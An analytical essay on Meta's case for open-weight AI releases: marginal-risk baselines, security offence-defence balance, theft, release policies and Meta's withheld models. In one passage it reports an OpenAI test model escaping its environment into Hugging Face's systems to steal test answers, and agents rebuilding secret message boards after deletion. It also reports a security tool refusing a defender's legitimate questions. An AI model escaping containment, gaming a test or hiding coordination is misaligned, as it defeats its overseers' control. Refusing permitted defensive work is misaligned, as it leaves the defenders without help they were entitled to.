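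The specialist training achieved less, and OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. In biology, it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and some 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. In hacking, it could not complete any exercise on a simulated network without hints. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

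Two choices in the comparison could skew the results in opposite directions. OpenAI did not give its competitors' open models the same specialist training, so it probably overstated how far the altered gpt-oss was ahead of them. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, assuming that attackers could get around the normal model's safeguards by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. To the extent that they can't, gpt-oss gives them more help than the comparison suggests.

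OpenAI may also have missed some of what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, and that someone might gain more by teaching the model the material OpenAI had filtered out. A later attacker could apply better methods to the same weights. On hacking tasks, most failures came from general weaknesses, such as losing track of time or giving up on a promising approach, which developers were already trying to fix for ordinary customers. The result therefore applies to gpt-oss in August 2025 and is little guide to the open models of late 2026.

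Few developers have gone even this far. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, for four kinds of evaluation designed for the risks of open weights. One family had all four, and most had none.

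### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose, in the watch example, that developers release ten more open-weight models and compare each one with the model before it. Each model adds 3 successful repairs per 100 beginners, which is within the rule against adding more than 10. By the end, 65 beginners in 100 can repair a watch, compared with 20 using a search engine.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this as the danger of a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. A "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stays fixed. The paper also found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. A developer can exploit the difference. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company advancing at the same speed in smaller steps reduces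 the marginal risk of each step without making anyone safer.

The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can withdraw the earlier models to bring the baseline back down. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge a new open release against the previous one. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own method, writing that a series of open releases could gradually reach a high or critical level of risk without any single one making a clear jump.

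Using a competitor's model as the baseline brings further problems. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found signs of this approach in the safety policies of six companies, including Meta, which assesses under its policy whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. They could not imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because another airline had killed more people. They also questioned the assumption that a second dangerous model adds no risk to that of the first. More people may use the second one, which means more accidents, and an attacker may be able to combine two models to do what neither could do alone.

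A serious defence of the rising baseline is that it describes the world as it is. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects hardly anybody. NTIA therefore counted weights that were already public as part of the baseline, since restrictions work best on models that nobody has released yet. But it added that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, but that a moving one could allow "risk creep".

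A developer can use both baselines. The moving one shows what a single release would change, and the fixed one shows how dangerous the available models have become altogether. OpenAI used a version of both for gpt-oss when it compared the model with competitors and with its own High threshold. The fixed baseline can be hard to quantify once everybody has AI, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows one way to try. It uses historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models, then works out how much the models add.

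The search engine in Zuckerberg's letter is closer to a fixed baseline. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its results, but its search engine does not improve each time DeepSeek or Meta publishes a model. His test therefore gets harder to pass as models get better. Llama 3.1 could pass in 2024 and a much stronger model could fail the same test a year later. If Meta instead compared the stronger model with the best open-weight model available, it might well pass. The letter's wording favours the stricter search-engine baseline, but Zuckerberg called it only a starting point and did not say what should replace it once people had better tools.

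## The argument that wide access makes AI safer

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg proposed comparing models with a search engine, but he did not expect them to stay as harmless as one. He wrote that individuals might one day use AI to create "entirely new harms" from information on the internet. He thought open release would matter most then, because defenders would need models as good as the attackers'. Many people would say that a company should stop publishing its models at that point.

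Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that models could become dangerous, and he still argued for openness. His warning in the 2025 memo that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" was therefore not his first admission of danger. If he had changed his mind about openness by then, he must have come to doubt some other part of the argument.

### The argument in the 2024 letter

The argument has seven steps:

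1. AI can cause harm unintentionally, when nobody running it meant any, or intentionally, when someone uses it to do damage.
2. Unintentional harm covers most of what people fear, from bad health advice to models that copy themselves or pursue a goal at humanity's expense. Open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them.
3. Individuals and small groups may eventually use AI to cause harm in new ways.
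4. Governments and large institutions can stop them, because they have far more computing power to run AI on.
5. This works as long as everyone has similar generations of models, which open release encourages.
6. Closing American models would not keep them from a state like China, which can steal them.
7. Closing them would therefore mainly hurt start-ups, universities and small businesses, and might cost the United States its lead.

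Zuckerberg concluded that open AI would be safer than the alternatives. According to TIME, he also suggested that closed developers might be warning about open models because they make money by selling access.

Zuckerberg's example of large actors checking small ones was Meta's own social networks, where the company uses its AI systems to catch people who use weaker ones. But Meta runs those networks, so it can see and delete what an account posts. A government usually can't see what a stranger is doing with a downloaded model, so it has to stop any resulting attack, and more computing power may or may not help with that.

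### Whether outsiders would find the danger

Zuckerberg based his claim about unintentional harm on the history of software, where open-source programs can be very secure because strangers read the code, report flaws and fix them. In Meta's 2026 essay, he added that users can easily upgrade to the most secure version.

Weights are much harder to inspect than source code, because nobody can read 405 billion numbers and spot a fault the way a programmer often can in a line of code. Outsiders have to run the model, look for bad behaviour and try to trace its causes. Having the weights helps with this, but outsiders can't start until the developer publishes the model, and by then it is too late to recall it. Open release also puts the model on other people's machines, which is the same outcome people fear from a model that copies itself.

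Leaving the checks to the developer can also go badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through secret message boards, which they rebuilt after OpenAI deleted them. OpenAI failed to contain these models even though it had full access to them.

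The incident supports Zuckerberg's view that closed development is not safe by default. It offers less support for open weights, because a company that publishes its finished models could have made the same mistake during testing.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models hacking other companies, one involving a Meta model, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He objects to building superintelligence at all, so his argument applies to closed developers as much as to Meta.

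### Attack and defence in computer security

In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg used a thought experiment to explain how wide access protects people. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and repair flaws everywhere, and systems would become more secure than they are today.

Whether wide access makes AI safer depends on how attackers' efforts compare with defenders', which researchers call the offence-defence balance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives a common reason for pessimism: an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. It also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Attackers can also tolerate frequent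 failures, whereas a hospital must be careful about installing an update that might shut down its equipment.

Some evidence suggests that AI does not inevitably give attackers an advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied AI agents in live contests where each side attacked the other's machines while protecting its own. When a defence counted as a success only if the machine kept working, the agents defended about as well as they attacked, with no statistically significant difference. But the contests put both sides under the same rules, while real organisations often take weeks to install a fix they already have.

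*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge" organisations, which lag behind the companies that pay for the best security. These organisations are a problem for Zuckerberg's claim that large actors can keep small ones in check. Governments and technology companies have more computing power than criminals, but criminals can choose whom to attack. If they attack a clinic with one IT technician, Google's data centres won't help unless someone uses them to defend the clinic.

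Zuckerberg's best evidence comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems. According to 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a report on an article by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf, about 700 agents took part and left more than 17,000 entries in the company's security logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a commercial tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The tool refused to answer some questions because its safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. The team then switched to an open-weight model that Nvidia had developed from the Chinese model GLM-5.2. They could set its rules themselves, and they used it to reconstruct the attack.

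Willison considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Wolf wants the AI community to build open-weight models for defence and deploy them widely before the next attack. Wolf isn't neutral, because his company depends on open models, but the failure he describes was real and happened when his team needed help.

Zuckerberg's essay cited the same incident as an example of companies using open models to patch vulnerabilities. In 鲍's account, the model helped Hugging Face understand the attack afterwards, which is useful but does not show that open models would have prevented it. A closed developer can also fix the problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI did this in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through programmes for authorised security work, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in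 *AI #181* (2026). Such programmes would suit a company like Hugging Face, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software might not know about them or qualify for them.

Zuckerberg was right that defenders need models of a similar generation to the attackers'. Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120 times and the older GPT-5.4 only 54 times. Most other models managed fewer than 15. A defender a version or two behind may therefore be far weaker. But the same results show how much an attacker would gain from the release of a leading model, before anyone had time to repair the flaws it could find.

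In a passage that Willison quoted in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defences the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but said it must not become an excuse for recklessness. He was discussing how fast to develop AI, but the same problem arises with open release, because publishing a model gives defenders a new tool but no time to use it.

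### Why biology is different

Computing power is less helpful against a disease. Defenders could use AI to design a vaccine, but they couldn't send it out overnight like a software fix. They would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people while the disease spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

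In 2024, Zuckerberg used one argument for all intentional harm, but by 2026 he had begun to treat biological risks separately. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported that, in a July op-ed in the Wall Street Journal, he recommended broad access as a way to improve cybersecurity. For biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly.

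In the August essay, he wrote that biological and chemical risks called for "additional humility" because there were few precedents. He pointed out that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wanted AI companies to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge.

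Zuckerberg did not explain how many examples it would take, how serious they would have to be or what Meta would change. Casey Newton of Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objected that Zuckerberg had no answer to harms that nobody can correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Open weights make this worse because Meta could not withdraw a model after it had contributed to an attack.

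Controls on materials are a better answer, because they work no matter which model an attacker uses, including a stolen one. Zuckerberg is probably right that physical goods are easier to regulate than knowledge. But he proposed the controls as government policy, not as a condition for releasing models. If he had promised to withhold the weights of some models until certain controls were in place, outsiders could have checked whether Meta kept its word.

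### Whether theft makes secrecy pointless

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China. He said China's spies were skilled, model weights would fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies were far from being able to prevent theft.

Meta had published Llama, so Chinese military researchers could use it without stealing it. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report from November 2024, described a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to process intelligence and support military decisions. They called it ChatBIT and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command. In another paper, researchers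 at a state-owned aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke Meta's rules. This was true, but Meta had little power to enforce those rules on people who already had the weights. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT could do much because its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

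Pineau's reply is more relevant because she addressed whether the release had done any harm. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. So the report shows that Llama reached China's military research institutes, but it is weak evidence that the model made China's military stronger. The same month, Meta changed its rules to let US government agencies use Llama for defence work. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, discussed that decision alongside China's military use of open models.

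William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, shared Zuckerberg's doubts about secrecy. He told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", since leading Chinese and American scientists worked together so much.

Still, theft and free release have different effects. A thief may keep a stolen model secret, whereas an open release also reaches aviation companies, police forces and anyone else who wants it. Theft can also take time, and by 2026 Zuckerberg valued even a two-month lead. The poor security he described in 2024 was a reason for companies to improve it, as well as a reason to doubt that secrecy would work.

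By 2026, Chinese companies were publishing some of the best open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Zuckerberg presented Meta's openness as critical to challenging developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the essay, he opposed restrictions on foreign open models but supported American export controls on chips. These positions are compatible if computing power matters more than access to models. He had assumed this in 2024, when he expected the side with more computing power to win.

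### Who gains most from a release

The letter treated China and small attackers separately. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) used a mathematical model to compare how long both groups, and defenders, would need to find a substitute for a closed AI model. Well-resourced attackers might steal the model's weights, train their own model on its answers or use a foreign model. Defenders with little money have fewer options, and opportunistic attackers may have almost none.

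Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of finding a substitute. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the probability that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release adds this same share of the model's usefulness for that group at that date, since a group that would have found a substitute by then gains nothing. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

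| Group | Still without a substitute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, Zuckerberg is right that secrecy may hold back defenders more than it does foreign spies. But an open release helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would otherwise have no comparable model. These are the small actors he expected governments and large companies to control. He could therefore be right about China but wrong that wide access makes AI safer.

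Opportunistic attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that Hugging Face still hosts many versions without them, and these are easy to find. George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, warned in November that capabilities close to the frontier were now available to anyone, whatever their intentions.

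Commey compares four release policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is the best policy under some assumptions, and the paper does not conclude that companies should keep their models closed. The results depend strongly on the numbers chosen. The rates in the table are also assumptions, so they can't settle how quickly a real attacker would find a substitute. They do make clear that Zuckerberg would have to show that the benefits of openness, including what defenders can do with a model, outweigh the harm from all the people who gain access to it.

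He offered one way to help defenders in the 2026 essay. He proposed that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers who could help it find and repair flaws in critical systems. In Commey's terms, this succeeds if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. If defenders complete the work at an average rate of μ per year and have a head start of τ years, the probability of success is:

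μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose the repairs take six months on average, so μ is 2, and λ is 0.95 as before. A two-month head start gives defenders a 26% chance of finishing in time, and six months gives them 52%. Even with an unlimited head start, the chance would be only 68%, because attackers might find a substitute first. Zuckerberg was keen to avoid delaying releases. Sharing models with defenders during training could lengthen the head start without a delay, but an unfinished model may miss flaws that the final version can find.

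### The argument disappears and returns

In the 2025 memo, Zuckerberg kept the argument about empowering people. He wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible and wrote that a free society depended on giving people power. But he did not repeat his 2024 claims that openness would make AI safer and that large actors would keep small ones in check, and he now cited safety as a reason to be careful about publishing models. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* scorned much of the memo but welcomed this caution as a "glimmer of foresight".

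By the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg was again citing safety as an argument for wide access. He called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" in both the July op-ed and the August essay. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and 16 of "open source". Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

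In 2024, Zuckerberg expected large institutions to keep small attackers in check, but in 2026 he wanted a balance that favoured individuals, who would also check companies and governments. He still wanted those who stop criminals to have more power and resources than the criminals. But a government with enough power to stop every dangerous individual is hard for individuals to restrain. Zuckerberg acknowledged a constant tension in democracy between freedom and security, but he did not explain how superintelligence would ease it.

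Zuckerberg also no longer insisted that everyone have similar generations of models. He wrote that defenders would have more computing power and "in some cases" more advanced models. This arrangement is safer than the one in the letter, and it fits Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark Open while keeping Muse Wonder closed. But it weakens the case for openness, because he accepts that defenders may need better models than the public.

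Zuckerberg extended the idea to the risk of losing control of AI itself. He hoped that many AI agents with different goals would keep one another in check, so that no single superintelligence could take over. He thought it was most dangerous for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But he admitted that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity. It could then overpower everyone else with only a fraction of the world's computers. This is also a problem for the 2024 argument, which relied on the assumption that the side with more computing power would be stronger.

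Zuckerberg answered that people should direct most of the world's AI computing power towards their own goals. He argued that billions of people would adopt agents only if they could trust them, so by the time they had, developers would have solved the problem of aligning AI with people's interests. But wide use shows only that people trust an agent, and their trust can be mistaken. Newton objected that Zuckerberg was treating AI safety as a question of who has power, when developers were still struggling to control their models.

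### Wide access without open weights

Most of Zuckerberg's 2026 argument is about giving everyone access to superintelligence, which Meta could do without publishing any weights. A free service would spread the benefits to billions of people while letting Meta monitor misuse and withdraw a faulty model. Open weights, however, let people keep using a model without Meta's approval. This independence matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent any one company, including Meta, from having too much power.

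Several critics who support open AI made this point against Zuckerberg. According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with the help of Claude, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers and under its licences, Meta still controls what they all depend on. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important and wanted people to have it for protection against AI-assisted hacking. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed, even fully open ones. He wanted as much competition as possible, and support for open AI that did not depend on corporate interests.

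Publishing weights would partly answer Goertzel's objection, since people could then run their agents elsewhere, but it would not give them the computers to do so. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, notes that Meta is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. If computing power decides who can check whom, as Zuckerberg argued in 2024, these companies would remain far stronger than their users even if they published all their models.

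Others doubted Zuckerberg's motives. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agreed with most of what Zuckerberg said about openness but called him the wrong person to say it. He blamed Zuckerberg for replacing an open web with a closed social network and suing a company that tried to build on it. In his view, Zuckerberg had discovered the danger of concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race. The argument could still be right, but Masnick's criticism is a reason to look for commitments that would still bind Meta if it started winning.

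Mowshowitz saw the August releases largely as an admission that Meta's new models were not at the frontier. He was willing to reconsider the danger if Meta's models became competitive and stayed open. Two months later, Muse Wonder was rated among the most capable models, and Meta kept its weights closed.

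## Reservations stated and models withheld before July 2025

On the day Zuckerberg published the 2025 memo, someone on Meta's earnings call asked whether his thinking about open source had changed. According to Engadget, he answered that it hadn't particularly, because Meta had always "open sourced some of our models and not open sourced everything". Outsiders can check both his claim about his own views and his claim about Meta's record, since he had discussed the limits of openness in public for two years and Meta had announced several models that it then withheld.

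### From June 2023 to February 2024

Zuckerberg named superintelligence as a possible limit on openness about two years before the memo. In June 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the case for openness was strong at the current stage of AI. He said that nobody could mistake the models of the day for superintelligence, and that the largest LLaMA was roughly a tenth the size of OpenAI's and Google's biggest models. If Meta ever had something closer to superintelligence, he said, it would have to think about openness a lot more, and it had not decided what it would do then. He added that Meta's current position did not apply to everything it might ever make.

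The trigger here is capability, as it was in the memo. The reservation was soft, because Zuckerberg promised further thought rather than a decision to withhold. His estimate of how far Meta was from superintelligence changed more than the reservation did. In 2023 he thought there was a good chance that Meta was still far from it, and by July 2025 he considered it "in sight". His 2023 argument also relied on LLaMA being weaker than its rivals, a weakness Meta was spending billions of dollars to overcome.

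In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would try to build general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He wrote that the company would "open source it responsibly", according to VentureBeat. The word "responsibly" leaves room for withholding a model, but he did not explain what would make a release irresponsible.

He spoke more frankly that month in an interview with The Verge, saying that Meta would generally lean towards open source as long as this made sense and was safe and responsible, but that he did not want to be locked into something just because he had said he would do it. Under these terms, Meta could stop for commercial reasons as well as for safety. In the same interview he criticised companies that had once promised to share their work and then kept it private when they saw how valuable it was, though his own condition that open source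 make sense would have allowed Meta to do the same.

Two weeks later, Zuckerberg explained the policy to investors on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024). He said the company had long open-sourced its general infrastructure, in which he included Llama and PyTorch, while keeping its specific products proprietary. He also said openness helped Meta hire, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use. He did not mention this benefit in his July 2024 letter. He expected the strategy to remain right and described Llama 5, 6 and 7 as steps towards full general intelligence.

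His prepared remarks contained no safety exception and mentioned safety only as an advantage of open source. But the rule does have a commercial exception for anything that counts as a product. Instagram's code clearly counts, while a language model is harder to classify because it can run inside Instagram and also be sold directly to customers. When Meta began charging developers for Muse in 2026, it could have kept the model closed without departing from the rule it gave investors in 2024.

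### The April 2024 interview

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account of the limits three months before the letter, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel published it as *Mark Zuckerberg* on 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models. Zuckerberg said Meta was very much in favour of open source, but "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do". If there were "some qualitative change" in what a model could do, and Meta felt it would not be responsible to release it, he said, "then we won't".

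The last three words are the firmest he used in any of these interviews about withholding a model. The condition for doing so is much vaguer, because it depends on what Meta feels is responsible. When Patel asked for an example of a change that would give him pause about Llama 4 or Llama 5, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He said that any product can behave badly, and that Meta can accept this as long as it can limit the damage. He therefore cared less about which dangerous behaviours a model showed than about which ones Meta could not mitigate.

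Patel objected that users can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. He asked what Meta would do about a model that could look at a failed biology experiment and explain how to fix it. Zuckerberg conceded that bad actors would try to remove the protections and called this an issue. He then said people talked too little about another danger, that a single untrustworthy government or company might have a far stronger AI than everyone else.

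If Meta should withhold a model whose dangers it can't mitigate, and refusals don't count as mitigation because users can remove them, then Meta should withhold any model that is safe only because it refuses. Zuckerberg did not draw that conclusion from his test and his concession. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of the training data, which would be harder to undo, and he accepted that biological weapons might not follow the pattern of computer security, where a stronger AI can protect a system from a weaker one.

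He also said Meta would look at what its own staff and outside researchers had observed, work out what it could mitigate, and then judge whether it could release the model. He was optimistic that it could do so for the foreseeable future. When Patel asked whether much larger models would be open too, he answered yes, "subject to all the questions that we just talked about".

Later in the interview, Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a model that cost $10 billion to develop if it were totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah", Zuckerberg replied. He said Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI, perhaps more than a hundred billion, so if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more efficiently, the savings alone could be worth billions.

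But he said the decision would be trickier if the model became "more of the product itself", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He did not think Meta was in that position yet. This explicit commercial reservation is easier to apply than the one about safety, because outsiders can see whether Meta is selling a model but not whether it feels that a release would be irresponsible.

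Zuckerberg told Patel that investors were wrong to assume open source had to be a temporary stage before Meta made its models proprietary. He compared them to people in ancient Rome before the emperor Augustus, who thought of peace as the short interval before their enemies attacked again. Two years later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, then published the weights of a later version.

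Near the end, Patel said he wished Meta would write down which specific findings would stop it from releasing a model, as other developers had, so that the company would be prepared and the public would know what to expect. Zuckerberg called this a fair point with regard to existential risk. He said Meta was focusing on harms that people already suffered, such as fraud and violence, and guessed that these would remain the main ones for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. The next generation, Llama 4, came out in April 2025.

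### The Seoul commitments

A month after the interview, Meta and 15 other companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published on 21 May 2024. The signatories promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one.

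A company may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the risk left after its precautions would stay below the threshold. If no precautions can achieve that, the company has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to the UK government, each company was to publish its framework before the AI summit in France in early 2025, and to consult trusted bodies, including its home government where appropriate, when setting its thresholds.

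The commitments set a condition, whereas Zuckerberg had expressed only reservations in interviews. He had told Patel that Meta would withhold a model if it felt that releasing it was irresponsible. The commitments required Meta to say in advance what level of risk would be too high, and outsiders could then compare its decisions with its rule. However, the commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

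The rule is also stricter for a company that publishes weights. A closed developer can count its filters and user monitoring as precautions, but Meta can't rely on either once it has published a model's weights. The same model might therefore fall below the threshold as a paid service but exceed it as a download. The signatories promised not to "deploy" a model above the threshold and did not mention publishing weights, but it would make no sense to read the promise as letting a company give away a model that it is not allowed to run for customers.

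The commitments also list strong security for unreleased weights as an example of a precaution. Meta signed this document, which treats poor security as a problem for companies to fix, two months before Zuckerberg cited poor security as an argument for openness.

When Zuckerberg published the letter, Meta had accepted the condition but had not published any thresholds, so nobody outside the company could have worked out which future Llama models the condition would rule out. Meta (2025) published the thresholds on 3 February 2025, in a framework under which it would not release a model it rated high-risk.

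### What the 2024 letter left out

Zuckerberg did not explicitly say in the letter that Meta might withhold a model. He wrote that Meta was committed to open source AI but did not add, as he had in the April interview with Patel, that this did not cover everything it made. He also did not mention the promise in Seoul. He did discuss many of the same topics as in the interview, so each reservation he expressed there can be compared with what he wrote in the letter.

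By July 2024, Zuckerberg had turned his two commercial reservations into reasons for releasing models openly. In April he had said that releasing a model would give away no great advantage "especially if there are other competitive models out there", and in July he predicted that competition would continue. He had also worried in April about what Meta would do if the model became the product. In July he cited the fact that Meta did not sell access to its models, but no longer mentioned that this might change.

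The reservation about capability disappeared more completely. The new kinds of harm that Zuckerberg foresaw in the letter sound like the qualitative change he had described in April, but he now treated them as a reason for wide access. He wrote that Meta tested its models before release to find and mitigate serious risks, but he did not say what Meta would do if it found one it couldn't mitigate, which he had told Patel was the important case.

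A start-up in Zuckerberg's audience might have chosen Llama in July 2024 partly because it expected Llama 5 and Llama 6 to be open too. He encouraged that expectation when he wrote that Llama had to be open generation after generation, but the start-up would have wanted to know that he had not committed to keeping future models open.

In Zuckerberg's defence, the 2024 letter accompanied a product launch, and few companies would use a launch to list the circumstances in which they might stop releasing models openly. He had also stated his reservations in a public interview three months earlier, so he was entitled to say in 2025 that he had never promised to release everything. It is harder to accept that the memo merely continued what he had been telling developers, because the letter, his longest written statement on the subject, did not mention those reservations.

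### The April 2025 interview

Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again on 29 April 2025, three months before the memo, in a second episode titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. By then Zuckerberg took the idea of superintelligence more seriously. In 2024 he had told Patel that he did not consider runaway improvement in AI particularly likely. Now he found Patel's description of the theory that AI might soon automate AI research, and so improve itself very fast, "pretty compelling". He still expected building data centres and power supplies to slow progress. He also predicted that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI work within 12 to 18 months.

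He did not connect any of this with openness. When discussing open source, he treated its safety as a past concern. He said people in the industry had once doubted that anyone could build a safe and trustworthy open model, and that Meta's teams had done much of the hard work of answering those doubts. He did raise a security concern, but about models from other countries, which might write code with hidden weaknesses that a foreign intelligence agency could exploit.

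Patel asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models now that there were so many good ones. Zuckerberg worried that those companies would stop releasing them if Meta did not push them, since they had kept their models closed until Llama gave them a reason to change. As a warning, he cited Android, Google's phone software, which had started as the open alternative and become more and more closed without an open competitor.

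His only reservation was about the licence, and it favoured more openness. He defended requiring the largest companies to negotiate with Meta before using Llama, arguing that a company spending billions on models could reasonably ask for a conversation before Microsoft or Amazon resold them. But he said Meta would have to reconsider the licence if there were many other good open models and its terms began to put people off.

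This makes the memo's timing more surprising. Zuckerberg had already given a similar warning about superintelligence in the Fridman interview, and Meta's February framework included a rule against releasing dangerous models. Yet in a long discussion of open source in April, he gave no safety reason for withholding a model. By the end of July, he cited safety as the reason to be careful. He may have become more worried in between, or he may have decided to say publicly what Meta's policy already implied.

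### What Meta held back

The claim that Meta never open-sourced everything is literally true. Zuckerberg told both Fridman and Patel that Meta does not publish the code for its apps. Meta had also withheld models several times, which would have mattered more to a developer who built on Llama.

| Model | Date | What Meta held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Commercial use, and access for anyone it had not approved | Preventing misuse |
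| Voicebox | June 2023 | The model and its code | Risk of misuse |
| Llama 2, 34 billion weights | July 2023 | The weights | Too little time for safety testing |
| Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Permission to use them in the EU | Unpredictable regulation |
| Movie Gen | October 2024 | The model | Cost and speed; risks weighed for each model |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | The weights, at least for the time being | Too big for most developers to use |

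Voicebox is the clearest case of Meta withholding a model for safety. It generated speech in six languages and could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta said it was not releasing the model or code "because of the potential risks of misuse", eeNews Europe reported. The Stack gave the example of a criminal cloning a chief executive's voice and phoning an employee with instructions to transfer money.

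Meta kept Voicebox closed over the risk of voice fraud, an ordinary crime that affects one victim at a time. That is a much lower bar for withholding a model than the one in the superintelligence memo. Meta did not apply it to its language models, which can also help with fraud, and released Llama 2 for commercial use a month later. A plausible reason is that imitating voices was what Voicebox did best, while most uses of a language model are harmless. But Meta's statement about Voicebox did not set out a general rule for later models.

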